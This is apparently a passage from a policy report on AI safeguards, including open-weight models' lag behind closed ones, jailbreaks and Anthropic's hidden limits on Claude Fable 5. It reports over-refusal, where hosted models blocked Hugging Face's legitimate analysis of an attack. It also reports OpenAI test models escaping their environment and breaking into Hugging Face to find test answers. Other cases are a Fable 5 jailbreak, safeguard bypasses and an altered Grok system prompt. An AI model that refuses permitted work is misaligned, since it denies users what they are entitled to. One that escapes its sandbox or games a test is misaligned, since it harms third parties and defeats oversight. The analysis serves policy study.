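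Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers focus more on the public ones. The index also leaves out models with too few public results, and developers of closed models do not always release their best ones.

An overall score may be a poor guide to a particular danger. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse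 than a seven-month-old model that was not among the leaders when it was new. Its lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range of four to seven months.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability of the best open-weight model each day | 4 months on average | Leaves out unreleased closed models and those with few public results |
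| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | No active defenders in the simulated networks; little effort to get the most out of the open models |

Other cyber estimates are similar. Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The latest estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 16 October 2026), puts GLM-5.3, a newer model than those AISI tested, six to seven months behind. This does not necessarily mean that the gap has widened since July, because the two organisations used different tests.

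All of these figures give the age of the closed model that an open one has matched, which may differ from the time needed to match today's best. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. That score equalled the score of a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 60, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't show how long an open model would take to gain the other nine points.

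The lag also varies between skills. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than five months before Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on one test of exploit writing, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Barry's broader measure places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Both results could be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at writing exploits. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, so an independent repeat of their test would be valuable.

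### The Fable 5 bypass as a test

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how to apply marginal risk to a single jailbreak. After Amazon's researchers got the model to find software vulnerabilities and demonstrate an exploit, Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. It reported that Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and many other weaker models were also able to find these vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

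Kimi K2.7 is the most important model on that list because it belongs to a family of open-weight models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and nobody can withdraw downloaded copies. Anthropic and OpenAI host the other seven and could add safeguards to them. If Anthropic's test is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get, so suspending Fable 5 for almost three weeks prevented little misuse of this kind. The classifier Anthropic added afterwards would also prevent little of it, while still blocking some harmless requests.

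Anthropic did not report how many attempts the other models needed, what they cost to run or how much guidance they received. A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts can reproduce a demonstration but is much less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds reliably. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor.

The comparison does not show what a more serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could have exposed. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Even GLM-5.3, released two months after the dispute, was well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits in Z.AI's own tests. Safeguards on these stronger abilities were therefore still worth having.

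According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique did not reach them, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June. Officials might still have worried that someone would extend the technique. Weaker models could repeat the demonstration, but that does not settle whether someone would extend the technique, because it concerns only what the bypass had already revealed.

The "capability gain" criterion in Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks measures marginal risk. A jailbreak's capability-gain score should fall as open-weight models improve, even if the developer does nothing. A developer that wants to use the scale would have to keep testing those models.

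### Adding an open model to the exposure example

In the earlier example, the developer's patch after 17 days cuts successful misuses from 20 a day to one every five days, which prevents about 6,890 over a year.

Now suppose an equally useful open-weight model appears on day 120 and all misusers switch to it. From then on, 20 attempts a day succeed again. The patch makes a difference for only 103 days and prevents about 2,040 successes.

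If only some people switch, the number of successes prevented is:

P = a·(s0 − s1)·[(L − d − f) + (1 − w)·(T − L)]

Here L is the day the open-weight model appears and w is the share of attempts that move to it. The other symbols mean the same as before. The first term in the square brackets covers the time when the patch protects against everyone, and the second covers the remaining time, when it affects only those who stay with the hosted model.

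| Day the open-weight model appears | 10% switch | Half switch | All switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | About 6,290 | About 3,870 | About 850 |
| 120 | About 6,410 | About 4,460 | About 2,040 |
| 210 | About 6,580 | About 5,360 | About 3,820 |
| 300 | About 6,760 | About 6,250 | About 5,600 |

The lag hardly matters if few people switch, but it determines most of the patch's value if everyone does. A slow repair also loses a larger share of that value when the lag is short. Taking another 30 days to fix the flaw allows about 590 more successes, which is 9% of the patch's value if no open-weight model appears and 29% if one appears on day 120 and everyone switches.

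These calculations start on the day the hosted model launches. If someone discovers the flaw three months later, an open-weight equivalent may be only weeks away, and the patch will be useful for less time.

It is uncertain how many people would switch to open models, but the lower price gives them a reason to. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The safeguards on the two open-weight models barely hindered AISI's tests. Hardware is more of an obstacle for people who want to run a model at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

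Some misusers evidently stay with hosted models. The Cambodian scam network that OpenAI disrupted in 2026 was using ChatGPT to write and translate messages, which many open-weight models could have done. But OpenAI can only see the criminals who use its service, so we cannot tell from such cases how many have left. The people who switch may also be the most dangerous. If a well-organised group that switches accounts for 10% of attempts and most of the harm, the first column of the table will make the patch look far more useful than it is.

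### What defenders can do with the extra months

A delay can have lasting value if defenders use it to fix weaknesses that attackers would later exploit. For this reason, AISI calls the open-weight lag "preparation time". Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model.

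In the exposure example, 4,900 attempts succeed after day 120 if everyone switches. If defenders' preparations halved that number, they would prevent 2,450 successes, more than the patch itself would prevent. This is probably the best argument for keeping a model hosted even when an open-weight equivalent is only a few months away.

However, finding a vulnerability protects users only once they install the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per release. A rush to repair old flaws could therefore help attackers for a while, unless software companies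 shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

Defenders may also struggle to keep up. In October 2026, a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities became known as "Black October". Lambert's newsletter post *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert also thinks the reported strain on emergency security teams looks like the system working. More disclosures could mean that defenders are finding flaws first or that attackers are forcing them to react, and the number alone does not show whether open-weight models were responsible.

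Open-weight models can also help defenders. An organisation that was not invited to test a restricted model can download an open-weight one and use it to examine confidential code without sending that code to anyone. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders, but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

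The argument for preparation is weaker outside computer security. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks, while developing a new vaccine usually takes years. A lag of several months would leave little time to prepare for a new biological threat, though it could still allow smaller measures, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

### Stolen weights and copied answers

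A developer that has not published its weights can still lose control of them through theft or a leak, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* cites Meta's LLaMA 1, released in March 2023, as evidence that limits on who may obtain weights are hard to enforce. Both developers already intended to share their weights to some extent, so these cases do not show how easy it would be to steal the weights of a model like Mythos 5.

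There is little public evidence about theft from today's leading developers. The White House reportedly suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, but the group may only have used the model through someone's account, which would not give it the weights.

The damage from a theft would depend on what the thief did next. If someone posted the hosted model's weights online on day 30 and all misusers switched to them, the patch in the exposure example would prevent only about 260 successes. If the thief kept the weights private and accounted for 5% of attempts, the patch would prevent about 6,560. A government that stole the weights might well prefer to keep them private, and its attacks could do much more damage than the average attempt.

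A company can train a new model on a hosted model's answers without access to its weights, a practice often called distillation. Anthropic accused Alibaba of doing this with Claude. If a company publishes a model trained this way, other people can download some of the original's abilities without its safeguards, and the open-weight lag may shrink.

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, may work less well for abilities that the host blocks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models when UK and US government institutes tested exploit writing, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Hosted models often refuse to write exploits, so a model trained on their answers would plausibly have fewer exploits to learn from. If this explanation is right, classifiers on a hosted model also make its most dangerous skills harder to copy.

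This protection would not stop a developer from training those skills independently. Z.AI greatly improved GLM-5.3's exploit writing through additional training, though its results do not show how much of that training relied on another model's answers. If a company copies a hosted model by training on its answers, banning the company's accounts stops it from collecting more, but it can keep training on the answers it already has.

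## What adjustable safeguards cost users and who can misuse them

A developer that can tighten a hosted model's safeguards within hours can also block users' legitimate work or weaken the model's answers without telling anyone. Most such changes are mistakes or cautious decisions, but a company could use the same controls to hold back a competitor, and one employee may be able to change what millions of people read.

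### A blocked investigation

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had left off the classifiers that protect its public products because it wanted to measure their full abilities.

When Hugging Face began investigating the attack, it did not know whose models were involved. The attack left more than 17,000 recorded events, so the security team used language models to work out what had happened and which credentials the attacker had touched. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the records to leading models through commercial APIs. The records contained real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attacker's control systems, and the providers' safeguards blocked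 the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

The company did not at first name the models that had refused. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one. Anthropic's fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 does not help when Opus also refuses.

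Under verified access, a provider loosens its safeguards for approved users. Hugging Face would probably have had fewer refusals if it had arranged this beforehand, but it does not say whether it had applied to any provider. OpenAI added the company to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme only after the incident, and that programme does not cover Anthropic's models.

Approval would not have solved the confidentiality problem. The records referred to stolen credentials, and Hugging Face saw keeping all of this material on its own systems as a second benefit of GLM-5.2. An intruder with stolen credentials might also take over the victim's verified account and gain access to a model with fewer safeguards. Rob Lee, a former chief of research at the security training organisation SANS, argues that an exception process is no substitute for an open-weight model that defenders have already tested.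 An industry review of the incident, which he helped write, reached the same conclusion. Hugging Face also advises defenders to have such a model ready, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Most over-refusal is less dramatic. When Fable 5 launched in June, Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* collected complaints from programmers who could not get the model to check cryptocurrency code for flaws. A biologist said that even a greeting made the service switch to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" also triggered the switch.

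Anthropic replied that it had wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and would improve them after launch. The question about protein was getting a normal answer by the time the article appeared, so the company could also loosen its safeguards quickly. Individual complaints do not show how common the problem was. Nor do the low refusal rates Anthropic had measured for its weapons classifiers, because Fable 5's classifiers covered much more.

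### Hidden limits on Fable 5

Fable 5 also launched with limits that, unlike refusals, users could not see. These limits applied to requests about building frontier models (the most advanced AI models), including work such as designing AI chips and setting up the systems that train large language models. According to Anthropic's original description, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals or adding a small set of retrained weights.

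Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. By this estimate, the effect would be small overall but could be large for a few customers. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. AI companies probably send far more than average, which would reduce that share. Customers could not check the estimate because they could not tell which of their answers Anthropic had weakened.

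Anthropic limited this work partly because it could help other developers build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards, according to the revised version of its *System Card* (2026). Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that technical limits would stop the people most willing to break this rule. A spokesperson also cited national security, saying Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their*, 2026).

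None of these reasons explains why the safeguards were hidden. The company said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, that people can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust takes time. It said hidden safeguards could be narrower, which let it launch sooner with very few false positives. The trade-off is real, because attackers can learn from visible refusals which attempts have failed.

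The secrecy affected many more people than the limits did. Anyone who got a poor answer could wonder whether Anthropic had weakened it, and academics who tested the model could not be sure they were measuring its real ability. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included safety experts who usually agreed with the company. Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power.

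Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and software that used the API would receive a reason for the refusal. The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

The limits themselves remain. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's reasons for the limits legitimate, even if partly commercial, but criticises the secrecy. Willison would prefer the company to drop the limits completely. Outsiders cannot easily separate the safety motive from the commercial one, since a limit on building rival models serves both.

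### Models that change after customers have tested them

A hosted model can also change in ways its developer did not intend as restrictions. An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), gave the same tests to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and only 5% in June. The paper's first draft also reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which many readers took as proof that the model had become less capable.

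The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that every number in this test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had measured a change in the model's usual answer rather than in its ability to identify primes. When Chen and colleagues added numbers that were not prime, accuracy was 84% in March and 51% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar criticism of the coding test, in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted these programs as failures.

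The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but not that it had lost ability. The change would have broken the product of any business whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically, even if the model was as capable as before. Similar complaints have continued. Goldman notes that Anthropic quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, earlier in 2026, and that developers said it performed worse afterwards.

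Developers now offer dated versions of many models through their APIs. A business can test its product with one version and keep using the same weights until the developer retires it. People who use chat apps generally have less choice. A dated version keeps only the model the same, and the operator can still change the classifiers and account rules around it. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had the same name but a new classifier that affected routine programming.

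A fixed version can also disappear without warning. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on government orders three days after its launch, which frustrated customers across the cybersecurity and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A customer that needs a guarantee against such changes has to hold a copy of the weights and then find and install any repairs itself.

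### The altered Grok prompt

The safeguards a developer can correct fastest are also among the easiest to misuse. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the system prompt without authorisation, instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not publicly name the person.

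xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed a change to its own code, which it said had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. Stricter review of the prompt had not been enough, because other software could also change Grok's instructions.

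A single employee could not alter every downloaded copy of an open-weight model this way, but the developer also could not repair them all at once, as xAI could repair Grok.

### The case for open weights

More than 70 companies signed a letter supporting open weights in July 2026. That month, advocates also cited the attack on Hugging Face in support of their case. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng (2026), founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a closed model carried out the attack, safeguards on other closed models obstructed the defenders, and an open model helped them. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but wants more emphasis on responsible use. He compares AI models to a hammer, which can help or harm depending mostly on who holds it. He also accuses closed developers of exaggerating the dangers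 to obtain regulation that would hurt their open competitors.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle*, that a company under attack cannot have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or its account flagged. He argued that attackers already ignore safeguards, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models are the fastest way to give them to everyone. His company's business depends on open models, but its security team had just faced this problem.

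The incident is weaker evidence against hosted safeguards than Ng suggests. OpenAI had deliberately turned its classifiers off, so the attack does not show whether they would have stopped a criminal using the public service. Attackers can also download GLM-5.2 as easily as defenders can. The incident does support Delangue's point about emergencies, when one false alarm can harm a user more than many on an ordinary day, a difference that a low average refusal rate does not show.

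David Sacks concluded from the incident that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. This marginal-risk argument is reasonable for reading attack logs, which GLM-5.2 could already do, but less convincing for writing exploits, because Mythos 5 was far better at this than any open-weight model. A month earlier, Sacks had defended the government's demand for a fix to Fable 5. That demand led Anthropic to add a classifier that blocked more harmless requests than before.

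Anthropic objects that powerful abilities can spread to people who remove the safeguards or never add any. It gave this reason for stopping other companies from training models on Claude's answers. According to Protos, it warned that this training could spread near-frontier abilities, which others might release without appropriate protection. The objection is stronger for biological weapons than for work people can already do with a downloaded model.

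### Checks on the developer's power

A public change log lets outsiders see what a developer changed and when. Anthropic includes one in Fable 5's system card, and the 11 June entry records that it had replaced the hidden limits. Disclosure helped bring about that reversal. Anthropic had described the limits on page 13 of a 319-page document, and readers found them within hours. If the company had not disclosed them, users might never have known to object. A change log therefore depends on the developer's honesty, unless someone outside can compare it with the running service.

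With notice, affected users know what is happening to their own requests. Fable 5's message about switching to Opus 4.8 lets a user rephrase a question, try another service or complain. After rolling back GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to announce even small updates. Advance notice works for planned changes, but it could warn attackers about an urgent patch, so a developer may have to explain that patch afterwards.

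Appeals are less developed than the other checks. After the attack, Hugging Face shared its experience with the providers, which may help future users but came too late for its own investigation. To be useful in an emergency, an appeal would have to reach someone who could lift a block within minutes or hours. Attackers would pretend to be victims, so that person would also need a quick way to check identities. A slower process would be enough for most appeals against account closures.

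An outside auditor could check claims that users cannot, such as Anthropic's estimate that its hidden limits would affect 0.03% of traffic. Developers already use outside reviewers to look for dangerous behaviour and weak safeguards. OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to assess how its models behaved during the Hugging Face attack, and the US government's CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards. An auditor could instead measure over-refusal by examining a sample of blocked requests, but would have to read some users' conversations.

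Verified access is already in use. Anthropic provides Mythos 5 to selected security partners and, according to Protos, lifted its biology and chemistry safeguards for some biology researchers. OpenAI encourages other defenders to apply to the programme that Hugging Face joined, but its announcement does not give approval times, which could be decisive for a company under attack. Hugging Face is well known and had just been attacked by OpenAI's models, so its admission is weak evidence that a small company would be approved as quickly. The developer decides who counts as a legitimate defender, and applicants it turns down will need a way to challenge the decision.
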